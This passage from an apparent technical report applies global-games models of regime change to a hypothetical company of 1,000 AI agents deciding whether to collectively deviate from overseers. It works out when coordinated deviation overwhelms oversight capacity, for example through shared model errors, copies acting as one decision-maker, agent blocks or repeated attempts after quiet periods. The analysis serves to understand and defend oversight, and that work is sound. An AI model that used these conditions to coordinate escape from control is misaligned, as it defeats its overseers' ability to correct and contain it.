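The result depends on how the market works. Angeletos and Werning's working paper (2004) includes a version in which traders are indifferent to risk and pay transaction costs that rise with the square of the amount they trade. When the asset's value depends only on θ, the price becomes more informative as private signals improve, but so slowly that very accurate private signals still produce a single equilibrium. The more general finding is that better private information also improves the public information drawn from it. This can make the outcome depend more on random disturbances in the price, even when there is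 only one equilibrium.

### Agents that watch one another

Bank depositors can see a queue forming, and demonstrators can see how many others have turned up. Angeletos and Werning also study a version in which everyone sees a noisy public measure of the share attacking. With private errors of 0.1, this measure produces multiple equilibria even if a typical error could make 105 deviations out of 1,000 look like 772. A small difference in θ greatly changes the number of attackers, so even a rough count gives a fairly accurate estimate of θ.

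*Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) shows that the observations need not be public. In its simplest example, each agent sees only its own noisy measure of A − θ, the margin by which the attack would succeed. Multiple equilibria exist if the precision of this measure is above 2π, which means a standard error below about 0.40.

In another version of the model, agents receive separate signals about θ and about A. If the error in the signal about A is always smaller than 1/2, there is a continuum of equilibria. Each agent can then tell whether everyone is attacking or nobody is, and has good reason to do what the others do. The agents can therefore coordinate on any critical strength between 0 and 1.

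Accurate private information about θ doesn't have this effect. As private signals become more accurate, the number of attackers also becomes more sensitive to θ, and the two changes cancel. Grafenhofer and Kuhle show that signals about θ carry the same amount of information about the others' actions however accurate they are, which also explains why the agent at the cutoff never learns its rank.

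One objection is that nobody can observe a choice that others are making at the same moment. Angeletos and Werning answer it with a variant in which a few agents move early and the rest see a noisy measure of those early moves. Grafenhofer and Kuhle instead interpret A as the length of the queue before the bank opens. People can still join or leave, and in equilibrium nobody wants to. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2024) makes the same point about two opponents who watch each other prepare and can revise their plans before acting.

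Grafenhofer and Kuhle distinguish this from seeing the results of past attacks or moves that others can no longer take back. An agent learns about θ from those observations, and in their account accurate private information of that kind still selects one outcome. In the AI case, records of past failures would then be less dangerous than a channel where agents could see others preparing and change their own plans.

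### Cues unrelated to the regime's strength

If everyone sees a sunspot perfectly, the model has too many equilibria, because the agents can attach any meaning to the sunspot. *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack* (Mitkov, 2025) finds that slightly different private readings of the sunspot can determine how often an attack occurs.

In Mitkov's model, the regime's strength is known, but a defender chooses how well to protect the regime. The agents cannot see this choice, and the defender cannot commit to it in advance. The more likely the defender thinks an attack is, the more protection it chooses, which makes attacking less rewarding. Attacking is not a dominant strategy for any agent, so the usual argument for a single threshold cannot start.

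Suppose an attack succeeds if at least 40% of the agents take part. Attacking lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3, and success raises it by v. A defender who expects an attack with probability q leaves attackers v = 1 − q to take. These numbers are illustrative and satisfy Mitkov's assumptions. If everyone sees the sunspot perfectly, each agent knows whether the others will attack, and joining them is worthwhile as long as v is at least 0.3. Any attack probability up to 0.7 is then an equilibrium.

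If the agents see the sunspot with tiny private errors, an agent at the cutoff considers every attacking share equally likely, as in a global game. It sees a 60% chance of success and is indifferent only if 0.6v = 0.3, so both v and the probability of an attack must be 0.5. The quiet equilibrium, in which the agents ignore the sunspot and nobody attacks, still exists, but 0.5 is the only probability with which the sunspot can trigger an attack.

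In Mitkov's model, the probability of an attack changes gradually with the underlying conditions, whereas in the global game the outcome changes abruptly at θ*.

### Systems with a common origin

Many AI agents may run on the same model or have learned from the same data, and economists have begun to study what this means for financial markets. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe because it amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, describe the model as a global game in which AI processes information better, relies on common data sources and acts faster. These differences can make the change from stability to crisis more abrupt.

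Better information processing corresponds to a higher β, which makes the number of attackers change more sharply around the threshold. Speed has no separate role in the static game because everyone moves at once, but overseers who need time to isolate agents will have a lower θ if the agents act faster. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how effectively the authorities engage with AI. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* therefore recommends that the authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of financial firms, prepare automated crisis facilities and monitor how firms use AI.

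"Common data" could mean several things in the regime game, and they have different consequences:

- **A public signal:** all the agents see the same report and know that they all see it. They also have private estimates to compare with it.
- **A shared error:** something in the agents' common training makes them all misjudge θ by the same amount. None of them knows the size of this error, and each also has a small private error.
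- **Copies that decide as one:** the agents reach a single decision, and all of them carry it out.

As shown above, a public signal can restore multiple equilibria. A shared error leaves a single equilibrium but makes it random whether the regime survives. Copies that act as a single decision-maker do not face a coordination problem.

### An error that every agent shares

The following calculation is this report's own. Each agent's signal is x = θ + η + ε. The shared error η has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The private error ε is tiny and independent across agents. The agents have a flat prior on θ, and c is 0.6.

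An agent at the cutoff x* cannot tell how its signal ranks among the others. The shared error moves every signal by the same amount, so only the private errors affect the ranking. The agent therefore still considers every attacking share equally likely.

Its estimate of θ is also x*, now with a standard deviation of about 0.1, almost entirely because of η. As before, this agent expects an attack on a regime of strength θ to succeed with probability 1 − θ. Averaging over the agent's beliefs about θ gives a probability of success of 1 − x*. (This ignores the chance that θ lies outside 0 to 1, which is negligible for a cutoff this far from both ends.) The agent is indifferent when 1 − x* = c, so x* is 0.40. The probability of success falls as the cutoff rises, so only one cutoff satisfies this condition.

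The agents all see nearly the same number, θ + η. If it is below 0.40, almost all of them deviate, and if it is above 0.40, almost none do. When the true capacity θ is 0.5, almost all of them deviate if η is below −0.1, which is one standard deviation below its mean. This happens about 16% of the time.

The table compares this with the original example, where each agent had its own independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1:

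| Overseers' capacity, θ | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 772 deviate; oversight fails | Oversight fails with probability 84% |
| 0.50 | 105 deviate; oversight holds | Oversight fails with probability 16% |
| 0.60 | 12 deviate; oversight holds | Oversight fails with probability 2% |
| 0.70 | Fewer than 1 deviates; oversight holds | Oversight fails with probability 0.1% |

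At a capacity of 0.5, the average number of deviations is 105 with independent errors and about 159 with a shared one. These averages are not very different, but independent errors produce about 105 deviations every time, which the overseers can contain, while the shared error usually produces none and occasionally nearly 1,000. Overseers who see no failed attempts could therefore be in more danger than those who regularly catch a few agents.

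To keep the chance of failure below 1% with the shared error, the overseers need a capacity of about 0.63 instead of just over 0.40, enough to contain about 230 more of the 1,000 agents.

Adding more agents does not help, because the probability would still be 16% with a million of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) similarly concludes that when a fleet of agents uses the same underlying model, part of the expected financial loss in the worst cases remains however large the fleet becomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) also traces correlation between AI systems to common training data and similar architectures, but adds that AI can improve markets where the systems are diverse enough.

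The calculation depends on the agents' tiny private errors. If these were exactly zero and the agents knew it, each would know what all the others saw, and their common estimate would be a public signal. Universal deviation would then be an equilibrium at any estimate up to about 0.97, and universal restraint at any estimate above about −0.03. At estimates in both ranges, the agents would again need some way to choose between the two.

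### Copies that decide as one

If all 1,000 agents follow a single decision, they don't need to guess what the others will do, and deviating succeeds whenever θ is at most 1. If the group's estimate of θ has a standard error of 0.1 and c is 0.6, its best rule is to deviate at any estimate up to 0.97. At a capacity of 0.5, the group would almost certainly deviate and succeed. Separate agents with the same information would have failed because of their uncertainty about one another, which the overseers had been relying on.

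Sharing a model does not guarantee that agents decide this way. Anand and colleagues found that identically prompted language models formed different beliefs about one another when they had nothing to coordinate on. Other experiments measure how closely different models' choices are correlated. Philosophers disagree about how a copy should reason if it knows that the others will probably choose as it does. On an evidential view, it should count their likely choices as a reason to deviate because its own choice is evidence of theirs, while on a causal view it should not, because its choice has no effect on them.

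In an intermediate case, some agents act as a block while the rest decide separately. A large fund plays this role in currency markets. Giancarlo Corsetti, Amil Dasgupta, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed such a market in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (2004). In the paper's basic model, as Lukyanov and Yosifov describe it, one large trader and many small ones receive private signals and choose at the same time, so the small traders cannot see what the large one does. The model still has a single equilibrium, and eliminating dominated strategies leads to it. Another version lets traders move in sequence, so that one trader's action can signal what it knows to the others.

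A simplified case, again worked here, shows how much a block can change. Let a share λ of the agents act as a block that knows θ exactly, and let the others have independent errors as before. The block attacks whenever its participation would be enough to bring down the regime. If S is the share of the separate agents who attack, the regime falls when

λ + (1 − λ)S ≥ θ

A separate agent at the cutoff must put the probability that θ is at or below θ* at c. As in the original model, this means that a share 1 − c of the separate agents attack when θ equals θ*. The critical strength is therefore

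θ* = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − c)

With no block, this is 1 − c, or 0.4 when c is 0.6. For the same c, it rises to 0.46 if the block contains 10% of the agents, 0.58 if it contains 30%, and 1 if it contains all of them.

In the company with a capacity of 0.5, a block of 300 agents raises the separate agents' cutoff from 0.375 to about 0.55, because each separate agent knows that the block will attack if the attack can succeed. About 495 of the 700 separate agents now deviate. Including the block, about 795 agents deviate, and oversight fails.

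Most of this effect comes from the separate agents' expectations. If they did not know about the block, they would keep their old cutoff, and only about 74 of them would deviate. The block could then raise the total to at most 374, which the overseers could contain, so it would have no reason to deviate.

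## Regimes that defend themselves, signal strength or control information

The regimes described so far had a fixed strength and made no choices. A central bank under attack can raise interest rates, borrow reserves or tax money leaving the country. A government can post more police or spread false reports about how secure it is.

If a defender sets c before learning θ, the choice reveals nothing about θ, so the formula θ* = 1 − c applies and raising c from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the critical strength from 0.4 to 0.2. But a defender who already knows θ will raise c only when doing so leaves it better off, so agents who see the increase can draw conclusions about θ.

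### What a higher penalty reveals

*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) extends the basic model by letting the defender raise c, at a cost of K, after learning θ. The agents then see c and their private signals and decide whether to attack. A regime that survives an attack of size A is worth θ − A to the defender, less K if the defender raised c, and a regime that falls is worth nothing, less any K already spent. So θ measures both how hard the regime is to bring down and how much its survival is worth to the defender.

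The game has many equilibria. In one of them, the agents ignore any increase in c, so no defender spends resources on raising it, and the critical strength stays at 0.40. The agents ignore an unexpected increase because only a defender who feared an attack would spend resources on one, and an agent with a low private signal can conclude that the regime is weak enough to fall anyway.

In other equilibria, the agents stop attacking once c reaches a particular level. Only regimes of intermediate strength then raise c to that level. Survival is worth less than K to weaker regimes, and stronger ones would lose less from the small attack they face at the old c than from raising it. An agent who sees the increase therefore knows that θ is at least K. No agent can bring down such a regime alone, so each abstains if it expects the others to.

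Let c be the cost before any increase and σ the standard error of the private signals. The regimes that raise c are those with strengths between K and

K + σ[Φ⁻¹(1 − cK/(1 − c)) − Φ⁻¹(K)]

At the upper end of this range, the attack that the regime would face without the increase is exactly K. Suppose that c starts at 0.6, σ is 0.1, and it costs the defender 0.15 to raise c to 0.7 and 0.30 to raise it to 0.8. Three of the equilibria are then:

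| How the agents respond | Regimes that raise c | Critical strength, θ* |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore any increase | None | 0.40 |
| They stop attacking if c reaches 0.7 | Strengths from 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| They stop attacking if c reaches 0.8 | Strengths from 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.30 |

Suppose the overseers have a capacity of 0.25. In the first equilibrium, a harsher penalty would achieve nothing, and oversight fails. In the second, they raise c to 0.7 and no agent deviates. In the third, they would have to raise c to 0.8, and they would lose more by doing so than they would gain by surviving, so they do nothing and oversight fails. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the agents' expectations determine both the outcome and the overseers' best policy. The simple formula gives a critical strength of 0.20 for a c of 0.8, which matches none of the three equilibria.

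The paper warns that intervening can backfire by showing that the defender is anxious. In the equilibria above, though, the critical strength never exceeds 0.40, so the option to raise c doesn't bring down any regime that would have survived without it. The warning better fits another equilibrium in the paper, in which almost every agent would attack after an unexpected increase in c and defenders never raise it.

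These equilibria would be hard to tell apart by how the defenders behave. If σ falls to 0.01, only regimes with strengths between 0.15 and 0.17 raise c to 0.7 in the second equilibrium. Almost no defender would raise c in any of the three, although the critical strengths would still be 0.40, 0.15 and 0.30. *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of the paper by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, lists what can still be predicted. Stronger regimes are less likely to fall, only regimes in a small range of moderate strengths use a costly defence, and this range shrinks as the agents' information improves.

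There are multiple equilibria because the defender's choice conveys information and the attackers have to coordinate. A single large attacker with accurate information would bring down any regime with a strength below 1, whatever the defender did to c. The increase in c need not affect the agents' payoffs, since a defender could achieve the same result by visibly wasting money.

The agents don't need to see c exactly either. In the second equilibrium, defenders choose either 0.6 or 0.7, so an agent with a slightly wrong reading of c still knows which they chose. The paper also covers errors of any size, where some agents attack however high c is. Several equilibria still exist in that case, as long as the errors are usually small.

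The assumption that stronger regimes value survival more may not fit human overseers, who could want to keep control just as much when their capacity is low. Angeletos and colleagues show that, if every regime values survival equally, there can be equilibria in which only the weakest regimes with strength above zero intervene.

### Who gains from a stronger intervention

*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) compares these equilibria from the defender's point of view. The agents' errors are equally likely to take any value between −σ and σ. The result depends on whether σ is above (1 − c)/(2c), which is one third when c starts at 0.6.

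If the errors are smaller than this, no defender is better off in an equilibrium where the agents respond only to a larger increase. For example, suppose σ is 0.1 and the regime's strength is 0.36. The defender does not intervene whether the agents respond to an increase costing 0.15 or only to one costing 0.30, but it faces no attackers in the first case and 25% of the agents attack in the second.

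When errors are larger, a bigger increase still hurts the defenders that make it, but it helps stronger ones that do not. If σ is 0.5, 12.5% of the agents attack a regime of strength 0.8 in the first case and 5% do in the second.

The difference comes from what the agents infer when c stays the same, which is that the regime is either too weak to bear the cost of an increase or too strong to need one. A higher cost of increasing c adds weak regimes to the first group. When private signals are poor, it also adds many strong regimes to the second group (those between 0.55 and 0.775 in the example), so the agents become less inclined to attack when they see no increase.

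In the equilibria Lukyanov compares, nobody attacks a regime that has intervened, so his formal result doesn't show that a very high c can be a "signal of fear" that invites attacks, as he suggests. Weak regimes lose because intervening reduces their payoff more or becomes too burdensome for them to do. The result also compares cases that differ in what the agents expect, and a defender cannot choose those expectations.

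### Secret defences

When a defender prepares in secret, potential attackers learn nothing from its preparations. Jann and Schottmüller (2021), in *Regime change games with an active defender*, found that the game with secret preparations has a single equilibrium if there are enough potential attackers. In that equilibrium, the defender has almost no defences and attacks almost never occur.

The working paper that preceded it, *How Jeremy Bentham would defend against coordinated attacks* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2015), presents the model as a prison. In 1787 Bentham proposed the panopticon, a building in which the prisoners could see neither the guards nor one another. In the model, a warden chooses how many guards to pay for, and the prisoners decide whether to revolt without seeing that number. Those who revolt escape if they outnumber the guards. The warden would rather pay for one guard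 per prisoner than have a breakout.

In the example of the company with 1,000 AI agents, suppose c is 0.6 and a successful breach would cost the overseers 2,000 times as much as the capacity to stop one agent. If the overseers were sure that nobody would deviate, they would pay for no defences, and then any agent could escape alone. If they were sure that everybody would deviate, they would pay for full capacity, and deviating would be pointless. Neither case can be an equilibrium, so both sides have to randomize.

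The overseers choose between having no defences and having enough to stop one agent. An agent is willing to deviate only if its chance of success is at least 60%, so in equilibrium the overseers have no defences about 60% of the time. They are indifferent between the two when the chance that exactly one agent deviates is 1 in 2,000. Each agent therefore deviates with a probability of about 1 in 2 million, and the chance of a breach is about 3 in 10,000.

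Larger defences cannot be part of an equilibrium when there are many agents. If the agents randomize independently, the number who deviate will be close to its average. Overseers with a capacity near that average would face a serious risk of a breach. They would add capacity, because a little more would nearly eliminate that risk. If their capacity were well above the average, no agent would see a 60% chance of success, so none would deviate.

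When c is 0.6, overseers whose capacity is visible need to be able to stop about 400 agents, by the formula θ* = 1 − c. If they keep their defences secret, their expected cost, including the rare breaches, falls to about the cost of stopping one agent.

The saving depends on the agents deciding separately. In Jann and Schottmüller's model, if the prisoners can coordinate perfectly, the warden's expected loss equals the cost of one guard per prisoner, whether or not the guards are visible. Copies of an AI model that act on a single decision would also remove the saving. Jann and Schottmüller add that this kind of surveillance becomes much more expensive if someone reveals how much of it there is.

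### A hidden defender with limited capacity

Lukyanov and Yosifov also assume that the defender acts in secret, but their model can have three equilibria. The defender is a large investor who wants a currency peg to survive. The investor receives a private signal of θ and decides whether to step in at the same time as the traders decide whether to sell. Stepping in costs the investor c_L, where the peg's survival is worth 1, and offsets sales by a share λ of the traders. The peg then falls only if A − λ is at least θ.

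Let a be the critical strength when the investor steps in and b the higher critical strength when the investor stays out. The investor changes the outcome only if θ lies between a and b, because the peg falls anyway at lower strengths and survives anyway at higher ones. The investor therefore steps in only after an intermediate signal, one for which the probability that θ lies between a and b is greater than c_L. This range of signals is the investor's interval response.

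In the standard model, there is only one critical strength because the expected payoff of the trader at the cutoff falls steadily as b rises, so it equals zero only once. With a hidden investor, this trader also has to subtract the chance that the investor will turn a successful attack into a failure:

- **When b is close to 0,** the chance is negligible, because the trader at the cutoff has such a low signal that it expects the peg to fall even with the investor's help.
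- **At somewhat higher values of b,** the investor's help is likely to matter, and the chance can be large enough to make the trader's payoff negative.
- **As b rises further,** the investor becomes less likely to change the outcome and eventually stays out altogether. The payoff becomes positive again before its usual decline takes it back below zero.

The payoff can therefore equal zero at three values of b. In the paper's example, c is 0.919 for the traders, c_L is 0.71 and λ is 0.8. The standard errors are about 0.35 for the traders and 0.22 for the investor, and the prior is almost flat. The three equilibria are:

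| Critical strength without help, b | Critical strength with help, a | Traders sell at signals up to | Investor steps in at signals between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.620 | −0.943 | −0.487 and −0.129 |
| 0.044 | −0.437 | −0.560 | −0.236 and −0.157 |
| 0.081 | −0.360 | −0.413 | Never |

The last equilibrium is the familiar one, with a critical strength of 1 − c. Lukyanov and Yosifov proved, using computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds, that exactly three equilibria exist in which all traders use the same cutoff. They also showed that at least three exist whenever c_L is between 0.70 and 0.72 and c is between 0.909 and 0.929. If c_L is above about 0.926, the investor never steps in and the equilibrium is unique.

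They chose these numbers to show that multiplicity is possible, so the example is not evidence that it is common. The three values of b are also close together, so they would lead to different outcomes only for very weak regimes.

The two models differ in how the defender responds to a more aggressive attack. Jann and Schottmüller's warden can hire any number of guards and has no other source of strength that anyone could be uncertain about. If more prisoners are likely to revolt, the warden hires more guards, which makes revolting less attractive and leads back to a single outcome.

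The investor in Lukyanov and Yosifov's model can offer one fixed amount of help and doesn't know exactly how strong the peg is. From the first row of the table to the third, the traders become more aggressive and the gap between a and b shrinks from 0.62 to 0.44. The investor's help is then less likely to be decisive, so the investor steps in less often, which makes it safer for the traders to attack. Different expectations about how much help there will be can therefore each turn out to be correct.

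### Propaganda that rational agents cannot discount

A regime can also change what agents believe about its defences without strengthening them. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011), a regime secretly spends resources to make citizens' private signals of its strength too high on average. This propaganda can help it survive even though the citizens are rational and know that it may be manipulating their signals.

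The citizens cannot subtract the bias because regimes of different strengths choose different amounts of it. The propaganda would have no effect if every regime used the same amount, since the citizens would allow for it, or if the citizens could pool all their information.

Edmond finds that propaganda works best when citizens have a lot of information. For example, suppose a regime has a strength of 0.25 and citizens attack at signals up to 0.30, a cutoff held fixed here for simplicity. Propaganda raises the average signal from 0.25 to 0.35. If the standard error of the signals is 0.02, the attacking share drops from 99% to less than 1%. If the standard error is 0.2, the share drops only from 60% to 40%, and the regime still falls. In equilibrium, citizens adjust their cutoff but cannot fully undo the effect. With enough information, the regime survives at every strength at which survival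 is possible.

The reliability of information also matters in Edmond's model, where citizens learn from media outlets that give some weight to the truth and some to what the regime wants them to report. More reliable outlets make a given bias harder to produce. Whenever more information helps the regime, greater reliability harms it, and a given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same percentage increase in quantity. Edmond uses this result to contrast social media, which may increase both quantity and reliability, with radio and mass newspapers under totalitarian governments, which increased quantity but reduced reliability.

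Edmond's game has a single equilibrium, unlike Angeletos and colleagues' game with a visible penalty. In that game, agents observe the defender's action separately from their signal of θ, so they can all settle on any one of several interpretations of the action, which allows more than one equilibrium. Edmond's citizens see only a single number that combines the regime's strength with its propaganda, so they have no separate action to interpret.

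Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add an opposition leader who spreads counter-propaganda. They assume that citizens take their signals at face value, which makes the effect easy to calculate. In the running example, overseers with a capacity of 0.35 face deviations by about 60% of the agents and lose control. If the overseers could raise every agent's estimate by 0.10 without the agents suspecting it, only about 23% would deviate and oversight would hold. An opponent who lowered every estimate by the same amount would bring the share back to 60%. Neither side has a reason to spend anything on messages if θ is below 0 or above 1, because messages cannot then change the outcome.

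Some citizens in the model are partisans, who attack regardless of their signals. Neither the regime nor the opposition leader knows how many partisans there are. Without propaganda, partisans raise the critical strength by as much as a well-informed block of the same size would.

The paper is less clear about how much propaganda a regime on the brink of collapse would produce. According to the abstract, such a regime would produce none, but in the paper's solution for c = 1/2, the regime and the opposition choose equal positive amounts, which cancel out.

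### One pass-or-fail announcement

A regime can also influence the agents without deceiving them, if it commits to a disclosure rule before it learns its own strength. Itay Goldstein and Chong Huang studied such rules in a regime change game in 2016. Bank stress tests are a practical example, since a supervisor sets the test in advance and then publishes the results.

Suppose that an auditor can measure the overseers' capacity exactly and has promised to announce "pass" if it is above 0.20 and "fail" otherwise. As before, c is 0.6 and the agents' private estimates have a standard error of 0.1. The results for the company with 1,000 agents are:

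| Overseers' capacity, θ | Without an announcement | With the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 988 deviate; oversight fails | Fail: 1,000 deviate; oversight fails |
| 0.30 | 772 deviate; oversight fails | Pass: none deviate; oversight holds |
| 0.50 | 105 deviate; oversight holds | Pass: none deviate; oversight holds |

The critical strength has dropped from 0.40 to 0.20, although the overseers' capacity and the penalty are the same as before.

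After a pass, the agents know that θ is above 0.20, so none of them can think that oversight has already collapsed. Suppose they still expected a critical strength of 0.35. Without the announcement, an agent at the cutoff would see a 65% chance of success. The pass rules out capacities below 0.20, which lowers that chance to 59.7%. The agent needs 60%, so it abstains, and the others have to expect a lower critical strength. The same happens at every critical strength above 0.20, until no agent deviates.

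After a fail is announced, every agent knows that θ is at most 0.20. Whatever cutoff the others use, an agent at that cutoff would put the chance of success at 80% or more, so all the agents deviate. The announcement doesn't hurt the overseers, because regimes this weak would have fallen without it.

The pass mark cannot be much lower. With a mark of 0.10, an agent at the cutoff for a critical strength of 0.35 would still put the chance of success at 64% after a pass. The game would then have an equilibrium in which no agent deviates and another with a critical strength of almost 0.40. Overseers need a mark of about 0.20 to be safe whichever equilibrium the agents play.

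The pass mark must be higher when agents are better informed. If the standard error of their estimates is 0.01, an agent who expects a critical strength of 0.35 already knows that θ is well above 0.20, so it learns almost nothing from a pass at that level. The mark then has to be about 0.37, and the announcement protects few regimes that would otherwise have fallen.

Commitment gives the announcement a fixed meaning. If the overseers could choose the result after learning θ, those with a capacity of 0.15 would also announce a pass. The agents would expect this and ignore the announcement, and the critical strength would return to 0.40. A costly action such as raising c can be credible without commitment, because some regimes are unwilling to take it. But which regimes take it depends on how the agents will react, and the agents' reaction depends on which regimes they expect to take it. This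 circularity makes the policy traps possible. Under a committed rule, the strengths that lead to a pass are fixed in advance, so they do not depend on the agents' reaction.

Commitment also helps a defender who punishes attackers one at a time. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2024) models agents who get the chance to act at separate random times, and a defender who can take costly action against them at random times of its own. If the defender reacts quickly enough, the only equilibrium is one in which the agents do not coordinate, whatever the defender's budget. A defender who can commit to a punishment strategy does not have to react as quickly.

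A regime that cannot commit to a costly defence may be able to rely on its reputation instead. *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit* (Luo, 2024) studies such a regime when it faces a new group of short-lived agents in each period. The regime's reputation, together with differences in the agents' beliefs, leaves only one equilibrium payoff.

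## Repeated attacks and learning from survival

In Luo's model, the regime faces new agents in every period. If the same agents stay, they can learn about the regime's strength from earlier failed attacks. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos and colleagues analyze a game in which such agents can attack in every period until the regime falls.

### What survival reveals

Each period has the same payoffs as the basic game, and the strength θ never changes. In every period, each agent receives a new private signal of θ and combines it with its earlier ones, so the precision β of its private information keeps growing. Agents see only whether the regime is still standing, not how many others attacked.

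No single agent can affect what happens later, so each one chooses the better action for the current period. The first period is therefore the static game, and it has a single critical strength, θ₁, as long as the agents' shared prior is not too precise. If the regime survives into period 2, everyone can infer that it is stronger than θ₁.

Every agent now knows that θ is above θ₁, which is itself above 0, so none is willing to attack alone. The half of the elimination argument that starts from agents willing to attack alone therefore no longer applies, and there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again.

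Another attack, with signal cutoff x′ and critical strength θ′, is possible only if θ′ is above θ₁ and two conditions hold:

θ′ = Φ(√β(x′ − θ′))

Pr(θ ≤ θ′ | x′ and θ > θ₁) = c

The only change from the static game is that the agent at the cutoff now also knows that θ is above θ₁. Whether a solution exists depends on the agents' initial beliefs, as the two cases worked out here show. Both use c = 0.6 and signals with a standard error of 0.1.

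**A flat prior.** The first critical strength is 1 − c, or 0.40. Suppose the agents attack again, with a critical strength of θ′. Judging by its signals alone, the agent at the new cutoff gives probability θ′ to the regime being stronger than θ′, just as in the static game. Let p be the probability it would give, again on its signals alone, to θ being 0.40 or less. Survival has ruled that out, so the agent divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − p, and the chance that the regime withstands the second attack becomes θ′/(1 − p). This must equal 1 − c for the agent to be indifferent, which gives

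θ′ = 0.4(1 − p)

Since p is above 0, θ′ is below 0.40. But every regime of that strength has already fallen, so a second attack is impossible, no matter how much more the agents learn.

**An optimistic prior.** Suppose the agents start with a shared belief that θ is about 0.8, with a precision of 10 (a standard error of about 0.32). This makes them more cautious in period 1, and the equation for a shared prior gives a critical strength of only 0.19. As private signals accumulate, the agents give the prior less weight. If an agent's combined signals put θ at 0.30 with a standard error of 0.01, the prior hardly affects its estimate, and it learns almost nothing from being told that θ is above 0.19.

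If each new signal is as accurate as the first, β is 100 in period 1 and 10,000 in period 100. The table assumes that the agents have not attacked since period 1:

| Period | Standard error of combined signals | Attack | Highest critical strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Certain | 0.19 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.07 to 0.05 | Impossible | None |
| 5 | 0.045 | Possible | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | Possible | 0.38 |

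(The conditions also have a lower solution in periods 5 and 100, about 0.20 in the latter, but it is unstable in the same way as the middle equilibrium with a public report.)

Suppose the overseers' capacity is 0.35 in the company with 1,000 agents. About 7 agents deviate in period 1, and the overseers contain them easily. The agents may then not deviate for the next 98 periods. If they coordinate on the second attack in period 100, about 999 of them deviate and oversight fails. It is also still an equilibrium for them never to deviate again. The overseers' capacity and the agents' payoffs are the same throughout.

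### Quiet phases and the timing of attacks

Angeletos and colleagues prove that the mean of the prior determines which of these cases applies. If the mean is low enough, the only equilibrium has no attack after the first period. With a mean of 0.2 instead of 0.8, for example, the first critical strength is about 0.52, and a regime that survives the first period is never attacked again. If the mean is high enough, a new attack eventually becomes possible after every failed one, and there are equilibria with any number of attacks. When c is above 1/2, there can also be an intermediate range of means for which attacks must stop after some date.

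The multiple equilibria arise because survival gives all the agents a common lower limit for θ, while new private signals gradually make that limit matter less. They do not come from public reports or unusually accurate shared information, since a static game with the same information would have a single equilibrium in every period.

If the agents make the largest attack possible at the time and it fails, a phase follows in which no attack is possible. Agents learn more about the regime's strength from the failure of a larger attack. If the agents in the example attack in period 5 and fail, they learn that θ is above 0.32, and more than 20 periods must pass before their signals are accurate enough for a third attempt. Angeletos and colleagues call such phases "tranquility" and the phases in which an attack may occur "distress".

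This change is abrupt. In the example, no second attack is possible when β is 400, but at about 407 the agents can coordinate on one with a critical strength of about 0.29. Overseers who watched the number of deviations would see no warning, because nobody deviates in either case until the attack begins.

When the prior is optimistic enough, a regime with strength above 1 − c survives in every equilibrium, however many times the agents attack it. Weaker regimes that survived the first attack may fall later, at a date the model does not determine. Knowing a regime's strength θ therefore helps to predict whether it falls, but not when. This fits the long delay before the ERM crisis, which Morris and Shin had counted against models with multiple equilibria.

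Raising c can keep a regime in a quiet phase, but the increase needed grows over time. In the example, if we ignore what an increase would reveal, overseers must raise c to about 0.62 to rule out a second attack in period 5, about 0.76 in period 100, and eventually about 0.81. Angeletos and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, some defences may only postpone a crisis.

New public information makes the timing even harder to predict. If a public report arrives in each period, there are always multiple equilibria, whatever the prior. A bad enough report makes an attack possible, but it remains possible that nobody attacks.

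Agents may also learn how large a failed attack was. The overseers' survival suggests that they are strong, but if they only just survived, agents may learn from the size of the attack how weak they are. Angeletos and colleagues find that a new attack can then become possible immediately after a failed one, with no other new information. A detailed public account of a contained AI incident could therefore undo the deterrent effect of containing it.

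Agents can also stay inactive as part of their strategy. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) studies two players who gain from a joint investment only if an unknown, fixed state is good. They cannot communicate, but they see each other's actions. In the equilibria the paper constructs, both players wait for a set period while they collect private signals, then invest if they are confident enough. If either fails to invest, both wait for another set period. If the state is good, they eventually invest together forever. The game continues after a successful investment, so it is not a model of regime change, but it shows how players can coordinate after long inactivity without communicating.

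### If the regime's strength changes

Past survival is less informative if the regime may have weakened since. Suppose the strength falls by an amount that everybody sees. Returning to the flat prior, the agents know after the first attack that θ was above 0.40. The following results, again worked here, assume that they have received no new signals:

- **A fall of 0.1:** θ must still be above 0.30, and no attack is possible.
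- **A fall of 0.3:** θ may be as low as 0.10. An attack is possible, with a critical strength of about 0.40, but the agents may also do nothing.
- **A fall of 0.5:** θ may now be below 0, so agents with very low signals attack whatever the others do. An attack is certain, and it brings down every regime with a remaining strength of up to about 0.40.

Better information makes small losses more dangerous. If the standard error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the fall of 0.1 would make an attack possible.

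Angeletos and colleagues add visible shocks of this kind to their model. A quiet phase can then start because the regime gets stronger, and end because it gets weaker or because new signals arrive. An attack can also become unavoidable, which never happens after the first period if θ is fixed.

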